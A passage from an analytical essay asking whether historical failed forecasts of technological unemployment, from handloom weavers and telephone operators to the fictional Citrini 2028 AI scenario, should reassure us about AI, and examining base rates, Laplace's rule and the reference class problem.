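The forecast was a clear false alarm, and it failed because the forecasters underestimated private demand. Its failure is weaker evidence about automation, because peacetime employers still needed people. Fujita and colleagues found that 86% of a sample of 290 workers laid off around the end of the war were in work a year later, mostly in different industries. The sample left out anyone who did not work at all in 1950, so the true share was probably lower. Workers displaced by AI might not have as many jobs to move to, and AI, unlike the war, would not create a backlog of houses to build.

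### The 2028 scenario and its critics

When American share prices dipped in February 2026, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a fictional memo was partly responsible. The memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), was written by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. It is set in June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction", so nobody can score it as a forecast, but it describes in unusual detail how automation could destroy its own customers.

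A typical company in the scenario used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Because this saves money, the company has a reason to keep buying AI even when its sales are falling. Its former staff cut their spending, other companies respond by automating too, and the cycle repeats. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and many people like her do the same, which pushes down drivers' pay.

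The trouble then reaches lenders. Well-paid families with good credit records drain their savings to keep up mortgage payments, and house prices fall in cities such as San Francisco. Software companies default on loans because their customers have cut staff and cancelled subscriptions. Life insurers funded many of those loans, so the losses spread to ordinary savers.

The company's wage bill has fallen by $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of that, and the company keeps the other $15 million as long as its sales hold up. Whether demand falls depends on what the suppliers and the company do with the money. In Citrini's scenario, the biggest technology companies invest $150–200 billion a quarter in data centres, or $600–800 billion a year. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm that published a rebuttal, put actual AI investment at about $650 billion in 2026. The scenario's fall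 in demand therefore depends largely on the assumption that AI suppliers' sales multiply while their investment hardly grows, which leaves a great deal of profit idle.

Citadel Securities objected that owners can reinvest profits, pay them out or spend them, and that governments can tax them. It also attacked Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Measured output has to match spending by someone, so output cannot boom while every kind of spending shrinks. This is a fair criticism of the scenario's early stage, but it doesn't rule out the later recession, in which output and spending fall together.

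*The AI Layoff Trap* explains why managers might keep automating even when they can see the danger. In one version of its model, a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same task for 30, so automating the task saves 70. The displaced worker then spends 35 less on the industry's products. With seven equal firms, the firm that automates loses only 5 of that 35, and its rivals lose the other 30. Each firm therefore automates nearly twice as much as would be best for all seven together.

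The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. In this example, the problem would disappear if they spent half of the savings on those products. Because the model covers a single industry, it counts the money owners spend on other things and the 30 paid for AI as lost, although both are somebody's income. Prices in the model also fall until firms have sold everything they make. The model is a good argument that competition can push automation too far and reduce profits, but it does not show that goods would go unsold.

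Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (March 2026) called AI-driven mass job destruction "improbable". It argued that if AI did lower inflation and leave many people looking for work, central banks and governments would probably respond with lower interest rates, tax cuts or more public spending.

Citrini Research had anticipated this reply. Rate cuts, it wrote, would not change the fact that an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the product manager's job. That is true, but policymakers can support demand without saving her job. Cheaper loans can encourage building, and government payments can go straight to people who will spend them. Citrini's other worry is more serious. The US government raises most of its money by taxing people's earnings, so its revenue would fall just as more people needed help, and politicians might argue for years about what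 to do. The government could borrow in the meantime, and with prices falling it would not face the inflation that constrained governments in the 1970s. Whether Congress would act in time is a political question outside the scope of these models.

Falling prices would help less than the example suggested. A family whose income has halved still owes the same mortgage payment, however cheap software becomes. If such families cut their spending sharply while those who gain from lower prices save part of the gain, total demand falls for a time.

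### A slump or a permanent collapse

The spiral that Citrini described as having "no natural brake" does have a limit, because a company can cut its wage bill only to zero, and owners, investors and governments would still be spending. Demand would stay depressed for good only if owners left large profits idle year after year while governments did nothing. Citadel Securities adds that AI would have to replace nearly all labour. That is a reasonable condition for a lasting collapse but far too strict for a recession. Even a bad recession needs only wages to fall faster than other spending rises.

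Citrini itself wrote that "repricing is not the same as collapse". Even the scenario's headline numbers have a precedent in the United States, where unemployment was also above 10% in late 1982 and the economy recovered.

A recovery in demand would not necessarily help the people who lost their wages. If the owners in the first example spend the missing 90 on yachts and data centres, firms can sell everything they make while their former workers have nothing to live on.

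## Forecasts that came true for some workers or for a time

A prediction of ruin can come true for one trade even if it is wrong about the country as a whole. Britain did not run out of work during the Industrial Revolution, but most of its handloom weavers became poor while the cotton industry boomed.

### Handloom weavers and Luddites

Spinning machines at first made the weavers better off. In the early eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 it took 300. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) explains that weavers were needed to turn all the cheap yarn into cloth, and they still worked by hand, mostly at home. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn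 40 shillings for a four-day week.

In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". The spinners' experience probably helped to persuade him, since many of them had found other work and riots against spinning machines had died out after 1779. This was a fair reading of the latest precedent but already out of date. Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

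The committee met because weavers had petitioned for help, so the weavers had a reason to exaggerate. But Acemoglu and Johnson note that witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same poverty.

The number of weavers held up much longer than their pay. The figures below, in thousands, come from the same paper.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
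| 1806 | 184 | 90 | 274 |
| 1820 | 240 | 126 | 366 |
| 1831 | 240 | 187 | 427 |
| 1839 | 135 | 259 | 394 |
| 1850 | 40 | 331 | 371 |
| 1862 | 3 | 452 | 455 |

The weavers still had work in 1831, but it paid less than a third of what it had in 1806. Someone who counted only jobs would have seen a thriving industry with no sign of displacement.

The power loom, which is usually blamed for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, can hardly have started it. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were dropping soon after 1800, when almost all British weavers still worked by hand. In 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early machines were barely faster than a handloom weaver. Overcrowding in the trade is a more likely cause of the first losses, because the number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. The power loom then kept pay from recovering.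 By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

The historian David Landes thought many weavers stayed because they would not give up their independence for factory discipline, even at better pay. That was probably true of some, but in 1820 the factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs, and employers preferred women and children, who were cheaper. Older weavers found it especially hard to get other work because their "habits were fixed", according to an 1833 report quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*. By then, weaving districts were using poor relief to top up the earnings of weavers with several young children.

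Hand spinners also fared worse than Ricardo supposed. In 1770, hand spinning employed up to a tenth of the British population, mostly women. Schneider and Vipond cite research by Schneider that found few replacement jobs and losses lasting at least into the 1830s. Many historians missed this because they were looking for unemployment among men.

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and northern England broke machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The Luddites were defending particular trades, though people now use their name for anyone who thinks machines will destroy work in general. The weavers among them were right to worry. Schneider and Vipond are persuaded by the historian Alessandro Nuvolari's argument that machine-breakers mainly opposed machines that replaced skill and brought factory discipline. Cotton spinners had made a similar distinction around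 1780, when they complained to a parliamentary committee that the patent machines were generally owned by the rich, while small spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor."

The Economist doubts that technology explains the unrest, because riots in England were less frequent in the early 1800s than later in the century, when wages were growing strongly. This is a good reason not to treat every riot of the period as a protest against machines, but the frequency of riots doesn't explain why a particular crowd smashed a power loom.

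### Engels' pause

Hardly anyone disputes what happened to the weavers, but historians disagree about whether British workers as a whole went through a milder version of it.

In his 1845 book on the English working class, Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) gave the years from 1780 to 1840 their name and their best-known figures. In that period, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years the pattern reversed, and output per worker rose by 90% while real wages rose by 123%.

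In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a great deal of capital. While capital was scarce, its owners earned high returns, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of those profits and built more factories. Once there was enough capital for the technology, wages began to rise in line with productivity. The long wait for higher wages was, in this account, part of how the economy grew, because the high profits that workers resented paid for the investment that eventually raised their wages.

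Allen put this into a mathematical model in which saving depends on income from property, and the model reproduced both phases. He knew that war, bad harvests and the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846) had also held down living standards. Since his model worked without them, he suggested they might be incidental. That doesn't follow, because another explanation might fit the same wage figures equally well.

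In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer estimates of national output and estimated that output per worker grew 38% between 1780 and 1840. Wages grew 18% when adjusted with Allen's own price index, which leaves a much smaller gap than Allen's headline numbers do. Two other recent estimates put wage growth at 35% and 46.5%, which would almost completely close the gap, but Crafts saw no good reason to prefer the wage data behind them.

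His more important point was about prices. Suppose a mill pays a worker £30 a year, and the worker's output of cloth doubles while the price of cloth halves. The worker still produces the same value of cloth and still earns £30, so the mill's share has not grown. But if bread costs as much as before, the worker can't buy any more of it. The whole gain has gone to the people who buy cloth, and many of Britain's customers were abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to imports.

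To find out whether employers kept the gains, we therefore have to compare wages with the prices of what Britain produced. Crafts did this and found that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. In Allen's figures it fell to 44%. Crafts agreed that the share going to profits grew, but found that this came at the expense of landowners.

The Economist draws on this work to argue that "the villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines". War and grain tariffs raised food prices, which offset much of what workers might have gained. The Economist adds that wages grew no more slowly during the pause than in the fifty years before it. Productivity also grew slowly, because steam power spread gradually. In 1830, all of Britain's steam engines together had roughly the power of 1,000 modern cars.

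This answers Engels's charge that employers took everything well, and it weakens the case for using the whole British economy as a warning about machines. It explains much less of the fall in weavers' pay. Consumer prices rose by only about 10% between the early 1800s and the early-to-mid 1820s, while weavers' money wages fell by more than half. Cotton factory workers paid the same price for bread, but their money wages stayed at about 120 pence a week between 1806 and 1820.

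Allen notes that David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx all expected real wages to stay constant as capitalism developed. Ricardo and Malthus thought population growth would cancel any gain, and Marx thought labour-saving machines would. According to Allen's figures, real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830, so the pause would have made all three look right for thirty years before their prediction failed badly.

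Malthus's mechanism may well have been operating during those years. Population growth had roughly tripled, to 1.1% a year, and Crafts estimates that under the conditions of earlier centuries this would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead they rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820. A forecaster who saw only flat wages could easily have missed how much industry was already offsetting the pressure from population growth.

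### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

We can't tell what happened to individual weavers from wage records for the whole trade. We have more detailed evidence about individual American telephone operators. In 1920 they made up about 2% of the country's female workforce, and most were young, white and American-born. Over the next two decades their employer, AT&T, replaced many of them with dial telephones and mechanical exchanges.

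Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities switched at different times. They focused on about 2,850 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once. By 1940, 261 of these had switched. Because women's surnames often changed at marriage, they used family trees that people had compiled on a genealogy website to find the same operators in successive censuses. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, and operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not.

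Operators who were already working when their city switched did worse. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in any job by the next census. Of the operators of all ages who still had jobs, about one in ten moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch. Younger operators were less likely to drop out of work, partly because many would have left soon anyway. Annual turnover was as high as 40%.

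A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities showed that 51 had found work by the end of the first year, including 18 with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed, and many earned less than before.

Women who reached working age after the switch found most operator jobs gone, but the share of young women in work hardly changed. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which looks like a compensation mechanism. The compensation was weaker in factory towns and in places hit hard by the Depression.

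The finding about later entrants is somewhat uncertain. In the cities that switched to dial telephones, the change removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young women. It raised the share of young women in work by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than 0.8 points either way. Other jobs most likely replaced the lost ones, but by the usual statistical standard the data can't quite rule out that none did.

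British bootmaking followed a similar course in the nineteenth century. Schneider and Vipond report that mechanisation destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000. But the people who lost the old jobs did not move into the new ones.

### Coal towns and import competition

Unlike the displaced operators, coal miners often didn't live in cities with other employers. American coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, or about 8% a year, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. In 1953, near the end of that decline, national unemployment was only about 3%.

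Machines were one cause. Another was that railways were switching to diesel and households to oil and gas, so mines that cut their costs could not count on selling more coal. When a mine closed, local shops lost customers and houses lost value, which made it harder for families to sell and leave. In 1966 the commission's chairman wrote that the mining region of Appalachia was "evidence of our failure to cope".

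Moving away did not always help either. The commission described how farm machinery had pushed many Black workers out of the countryside and into cities, just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have taken.

Some of the best evidence on how slowly places recover comes from Chinese import competition, although in that case foreign factories rather than machines took over the work. Imports from China grew rapidly after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and they did the most damage in American towns that made goods such as furniture and clothing. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries faced this competition with areas whose industries did not. They found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still depressed in 2019, even though the surge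 had levelled off by about 2010 and national unemployment was below 4%.

*Places versus People* (2025) then followed individual workers. The number of jobs in the exposed areas had more than recovered after 2010. But young adults and immigrants had taken most of the new jobs, which were often in low-paid services. Few had gone to the former factory workers, who mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings.

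A town may recover faster from automation than from imports. When a factory closes because of foreign competition, the town loses its output as well as its jobs. A factory that automates keeps producing and may still pay local taxes and buy from local suppliers. The American figures are therefore better evidence that displaced workers tend not to move away than of how long a town would take to recover from automation.

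### Who lost, and who can claim to have predicted it

People already in the job, especially older workers, lost the most, and the recovery came largely through people who had never held the job. The damage to telephone operators was still visible up to a decade later, and the damage to handloom weavers lasted the rest of their working lives.

These losses didn't show up in national averages, partly because the groups were small. If 2% of workers lose half their pay and everyone else gains 2%, average pay still rises by about 1%. Unemployment figures would have left out many of those who lost, because the weavers had work and some of the older operators had stopped looking for it. Total employment can recover fully when new people fill new jobs, even if nobody who lost an old job works again.

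A forecast of mass joblessness that failed overall should count as a partial success only if the forecaster said beforehand which workers would suffer, or how, and that part came true. Some occupation is always shrinking, so if any loss of jobs counted, no such forecast could ever fail completely.

Jeremy Rifkin's list of dying occupations passes this test for telephone operators, but he deserves only a little credit, since their numbers had been falling for decades. "The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, deserves none for the miners, whose jobs had disappeared ten years earlier. Ricardo deserves more, since his 1821 chapter warned only that machinery could hurt workers. But in his example workers are harmed because the owner employs fewer of them, whereas the weavers kept their work for a generation and were harmed by falling pay.

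The same standard applies to reassuring forecasts. Ricardo's 1819 statement was right about the number of jobs in Britain but wrong about the weavers, who were already in trouble when he made it. A prediction that AI will harm a particular group, such as young people in exposed jobs, is a claim about that group's work and pay, so a low national unemployment rate would not refute it.

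## What a list of failed forecasts can and cannot prove

Even if a critic leaves out the forecasts that came true for some workers and counts only those that predicted mass joblessness for a whole country, the list of failures is long. The best argument from this list treats the failures as evidence about the people who make such forecasts. If someone has sounded the alarm over almost every new machine, and people are rewarded for raising the alarm whether or not it proves justified, then we would hear warnings about AI even if it were harmless, so the warnings are very weak evidence that it is harmful.

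The R Street Institute argues that alarm is rewarded, noting that Gartner and McKinsey, whose automation forecasts it calls completely wrong, are bigger than ever and still publish predictions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a magazine essay of April 2026, extends the argument beyond jobs. Since the First World War, people have feared in turn that air raids, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming would destroy civilisation. The essay says that a new justification for doom tended to appear whenever an old one lost its force, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which critics should judge separately from the pattern.

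Nobody could have written Palladium's list if one of its predictions that civilisation would end had fully come true, so any such list will contain only failures. Forecasts of joblessness don't have this problem, because economists could still measure unemployment if those forecasts came true.

### How examples get onto the list

Scott Alexander's objection to the argument from coffee also applies to much longer lists. A list of fifty needless worries shows only that there were at least fifty. We can't use it to work out what share of worries were needless, because we don't know how many justified ones the collector left out. Alexander argued that anyone who appeals to a general rule that people worry too much has to show that needless panics are more common than real dangers that people ignored. He thought nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

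He found the same fault on his own side. He had once admired an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. The story refutes people who are absolutely certain that superintelligent AI is impossible, but few people are that certain. It doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

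A 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI, argued that the people who warned about past changes had mostly been right. Its examples were that television made people worse at reading difficult books, coffee houses bred revolutions, and machines put textile workers out of work. A commenter replied with a list of warnings that had come to nothing, and added that picking examples of either kind is a poor way to judge a new prediction. The commenter wrote that sceptics claim people overestimate the threat from new things, so a rebuttal needs unbiased data.

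That is a fair demand, but it applies to the sceptics too, because their claim is also about how often something happens. A second difficulty was deciding whether a warning had come true. Both sides cited the old panic that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to devil worship. The essay counted the warning as correct because hardly anyone now objects to a devil or an orc as a hero, while the commenter counted it as wrong because satanism is still a tiny religion. The two would have reached very different totals even with a perfectly fair sample of warnings.

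A fair test would start by choosing the forecasts without knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every prediction about employment in certain newspapers over a century. Researchers would then separately list every large rise in joblessness and check whether anyone had warned of it. This would be very hard for technological unemployment but is much easier for recessions, because professional forecasters publish growth forecasts for many countries every month, whether or not they expect trouble.

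### Slumps and collapses that forecasters missed

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares the average private forecast for each of 63 countries with what happened between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as any year in which output fell.

| Date and content of forecast | Recession followed | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before: recession | 5 | 8 |
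| April of the year before: no recession | 148 | 1,145 |
| October of the year itself: recession | 118 | 33 |
| October of the year itself: no recession | 35 | 1,120 |

Forecasts made in the spring of the year before missed 148 of 153 recessions and raised only 8 false alarms. They were right 88.1% of the time, but someone who never forecast a recession would have been right 88.3% of the time. Growth forecasts gave almost no information, since a recession followed 11.4% of them, compared with 11.7% of all forecasts. Recession warnings were rare but more useful, because a recession followed 5 of the 13.

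The financial crisis of 2008 is the most famous of these misses. In January 2008 the average forecast was that the American economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by about 3%. Nearly 50 countries were in recession that year, according to Ahir and Loungani's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*. Forecasters had also missed all 70 of the earlier recessions in the paper's sample, so the crisis alone doesn't explain their poor record.

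Official forecasters did no better. In the spring of the year before each recession, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147 of the 153. By the following spring, it had caught 81 of the 153. But in a count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019) that included places as small as Nauru, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of slumps even by the spring of the year they occurred.

An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by rightly predicting one. That is the opposite of the incentive the R Street Institute describes. A columnist who wants readers has a reason to predict disaster, while a bank's economist may have a reason to stay close to the average. So we need to know who made a forecast before we correct it for bias. Incentives may not be the main cause of the errors, though. The same forecasters also underestimated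 booms, by about 1.5 percentage points even in December of the boom year, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that they lacked information rather than motivation.

Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, is the best-known optimist to have been proved wrong. In October 1929 he said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The Dow Jones index had risen sixfold in eight years to a record on 3 September, and on 24 October it dropped by 11% (Time, 2014).

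Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro (1988), in *Forecasting the Depression*, applied modern statistical methods to the data that Fisher and a rival group at Harvard had collected. They found that both forecasters had been consistently too optimistic, but that nothing in the data suggested the optimism was unwarranted. If so, a careful reader of the best statistics available in 1929 would also have missed the worst slump of the century, and Fisher's error doesn't show that he ignored warning signs. Data with no sign of trouble usually precede calm years, but they can't rule out a collapse.

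Forecasters also missed the collapse of the Soviet Union and its state-owned economy. Virtually no Western expert or official foresaw it in the years before 1991, according to Foreign Policy's *The Greatest of Surprises*. One likely reason is that people who hated the system hid their views, so nobody knew how many of them there were.

In an essay published in 1970, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and he expected a war with China to bring it down. He was wrong about both the date and the cause. But anyone who took his failed forecast in 1985 as a sign that the Soviet system was safe would have been mistaken, because it collapsed in 1991.

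After forecasters miss a crisis, people turn to the few who predicted it. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. People who put too much trust in weak evidence make more extreme predictions, so they get more of the credit when something extreme happens. Someone who predicted a recession in every country every year would have predicted all 153 recessions in An and colleagues' sample, but would also have raised 1,153 false alarms. We need to see the other forecasts of a commentator who predicted the 2008 crisis to tell whether they might be unusually perceptive or just gloomy.

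Machines did not cause any of these disasters, so experts' failure to predict them does not make mass unemployment from AI more likely. But it does weaken one common reason for dismissing that possibility, which is that most experts do not expect it.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts fail because people act on them. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can change what happens next. His example was Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists who preached this also encouraged workers to form unions, which helped to prevent it. Boldizzoni similarly told Kaiser-Schatzlein that failed forecasts had prompted the reform of capitalism.

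Some forecasts fail because they prompted people to prevent what was predicted. These self-defeating forecasts do not belong on a list of needless worries. But anyone whose prediction has failed can claim to have prevented a disaster. To make that claim credible, they should be able to name a specific action that people took because of the warning. The action must also have come before the harm was due and been large enough to prevent it.

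The millennium bug may have caused few problems partly because people acted on the warnings. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they were likely to mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, and they could check a repair by setting a computer's clock to the last second of 1999. They undoubtedly made repairs before the deadline, but it is harder to judge how much trouble this prevented, because countries that did much less also had few problems. Some of those countries may have used software that others had already repaired, or had few old computers. The programmers' forecast that unrepaired systems would mishandle dates is well supported, but the popular forecast that planes would fall out of the sky is much harder to defend.

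Palladium lists pollution among its failed apocalypses. The essay credits the normal operation of industry with solving the problem, but also reports that most wealthy countries required factories to clean up during the 1970s. If governments had to force companies to install pollution-control equipment, this looks more like a warning that people heeded than a failed forecast. But *The Limits to Growth*, the book Palladium names as the source of the prediction, cannot have prompted the main US clean air law, which passed in 1970, two years before the book was published.

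Reform can explain only part of the failure of breakdown forecasts. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced insurance against sickness, accidents and old age, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Reforms like these may well have made a revolution less likely, and Marx's defenders can plausibly say that they averted the misery he expected. But they could not have stopped the fall in the rate of profit that he also expected, since anything that raised the cost of labour would have reduced profits further.

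Forecasts of technological unemployment are harder to defend on the grounds that they prompted policies that prevented the harm. "The Triple Revolution", the 1964 memorandum on automation, could not have prompted that year's tax cut, because Congress passed the cut before the memorandum was written. Leontief's defenders would have to name a policy that created enough jobs for all the people he expected computers to displace after 1983, and there is no obvious candidate.

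### What an alarm adds to the base rate

Some invented numbers show how much a warning should change our minds. Suppose that 5% of technology waves (periods in which a major new technology spreads through the economy) bring mass unemployment. People sound the alarm in 95% of those waves, and also in 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 waves, we would expect:

| | Mass unemployment | No mass unemployment |
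|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,710 |
| No alarm | 5 | 190 |

Of the 1,805 waves with an alarm, 95 end badly, or 5.3%. The alarm raises the probability of a bad end only from 5% to 5.3%, so the sceptic is right that it's almost worthless. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, because only 5 of the 195 waves without one end badly, or 2.6%.

The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

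odds after the alarm = odds before × (how often alarms precede disasters ÷ how often they precede harmless waves)

In this example the ratio in brackets is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. However many false alarms there have been, a warning lowers the probability of disaster only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that alarms are less common before disasters than before harmless waves. That could happen if warnings often led people to prevent the disaster, but then it would be foolish to ignore them. Otherwise, a long record of false alarms can at most bring our estimate back down to the 5% we started with.

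The ratio also depends on who is warning. An and colleagues' forecasters predicted a recession before 3.3% of recessions and 0.7% of other years. That is a ratio of nearly 5, so a warning raises the chance of a recession from 12% to 38%. The forecasters missed almost every recession, but their warnings were informative because they gave so few false alarms. A newspaper that predicts the end of work every ten years has a ratio close to 1. An economist who dismissed the earlier scares but is worried about AI should have a higher ratio, so it's a mistake to judge both by the average record of everyone who has worried about machines.

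### How much two quiet centuries can show

The 5% was invented, and history offers no obvious way to replace it. Machines have never caused lasting mass unemployment across a whole country, so the simple base rate is zero. But hardly anyone thinks the probability is exactly zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way of estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it will occur in the next trial at:

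(S + 1) / (T + 2)

It is as if the forecaster had seen two extra trials, one in which the event occurred and one in which it did not.

The same history can give different odds of mass unemployment, depending on how we count technology waves. If we divide the past two centuries into eight waves, none of which brought mass unemployment, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 10 chance that the next one will. If we count just two waves, one of machines that replaced muscle and one of computers, the chance is 1 in 4.

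Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with two imaginary seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started with different beliefs about how likely a quiet decade was. Laplace's rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance, so before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance. Byron needed ten quiet years in a row, which he gave only a 1 in 11 chance.

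In the same way, someone who counts eight waves initially gave a completely calm record a 1 in 9 chance, while someone who counts two gave it a 1 in 3 chance. The calm surprised the first person more, so that person has moved further towards expecting it to continue.

Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to measure time continuously. Their formula implies that if an event has not happened in T years, the chance that it will happen in the next t years is:

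t / (T + t)

After 200 quiet years, the chance of mass unemployment in the next 25 is 25/225, or 11%. This estimate no longer depends on whether we count in years or decades, but it still depends on when we start the record.

| Start of the record | Quiet years up to 2026 | Chance in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 726 | 3% |
| 1826 | 200 | 11% |
| 1950 | 76 | 25% |

The Economist's growth figures begin in 1300, but medieval Europe had few machines that could have put people out of work, so those extra centuries lengthen the record without adding much evidence. Starting in 1950 makes sense only if computers are the right comparison for AI. The 11% also depends on how we define the event. It would rise to 21% if we counted the Great Depression as a case of mass unemployment caused by machines, which few economists would.

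Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Researchers had been trying since 1956, and after 64 years without success Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance that they would manage it by 2036. But the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which Davidson thought was far too high for such an ambitious project. Based on other ambitious technologies, he preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which reduced the 20% to 4%.

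When he counted researchers' years of work instead of calendar years, the 4% became 8%, and when he counted growth in computing power, it became 15%. Research effort and computing power were both growing quickly, so he expected many more "trials" in each coming year than in the past. Automation could work the same way. If the danger depends on how many tasks machines take over rather than on how many years pass, a fast technology could bring as much automation in a decade as several past waves did.

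We can apply Davidson's method to unemployment by starting with a 1 in 20 chance for the first wave. The chance then falls to 1 in 28 after eight quiet waves, or to 1 in 22 after two. The choice of unit no longer matters much, but the history doesn't either, because the result depends mostly on the starting number.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses another awkward consequence of Laplace's rule, which is that it gives a pattern no chance of holding forever, however long the pattern has held so far. In the formula above, the probability approaches 100% as t grows, so anyone who relies on the rule for reassurance about the next 25 years must also accept that mass unemployment is eventually certain.

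A forecaster can avoid this by setting aside some probability from the start for the event being impossible. Davidson set aside 10–20% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that market economies will always find work for people, and uses Laplace's rule for the other 50%. After eight waves without mass unemployment, the chance of it in the next wave is 1 in 100. After two, it is 1 in 16. So reasonable-looking assumptions about the same two centuries can give estimates anywhere from 1% to 25%.

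All these calculations assume that each wave is a separate test. Counting each failed forecast as a separate test would be an even worse mistake. According to the R Street Institute, a single 2013 report from Oxford researchers inspired many of the headlines the institute collected from 2015 and 2016. If ten newspapers repeat the same wrong estimate, that should count as one failed forecast.

The waves are not fully independent either. In each of them, most displaced workers or their successors found work partly because people could still do many things better or more cheaply than machines. If that changes, the eight waves don't provide eight separate reasons to expect the same outcome. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such overlap. If n cases have a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, eight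 waves count as about 1.8 independent ones, and Laplace's rule then gives a little over a 1 in 4 chance that the next wave breaks the pattern. The true correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero.

### Which class AI belongs to

Every case belongs to many classes, and an event may be common in some and rare in others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. AI is a new technology, and new technologies have not left most people without work. But it also substitutes for a whole kind of worker, as the tractor did when it replaced the horse. The same problem arises in forecasting the end of capitalism. Capitalism has outlasted every prediction of its collapse, but other economic systems, such as feudalism and Soviet planning, have ended.

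The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every major account of probability, including those that treat it as a person's degree of belief. He suggests treating all probabilities as conditional on something. A forecaster who gives mass unemployment a 5% chance should therefore add "given that AI is like earlier machines", so that others can see which assumption to dispute.

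The "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, complained that people, himself included, had begun to use the phrase for many other things, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts or feeling that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. Some of these methods are useful, but their prestige comes from research on proper reference classes. He had the same complaint about people who adjust a forecast for a suspected bias. They usually choose the size of the adjustment by intuition and forget to look for biases in the other direction.

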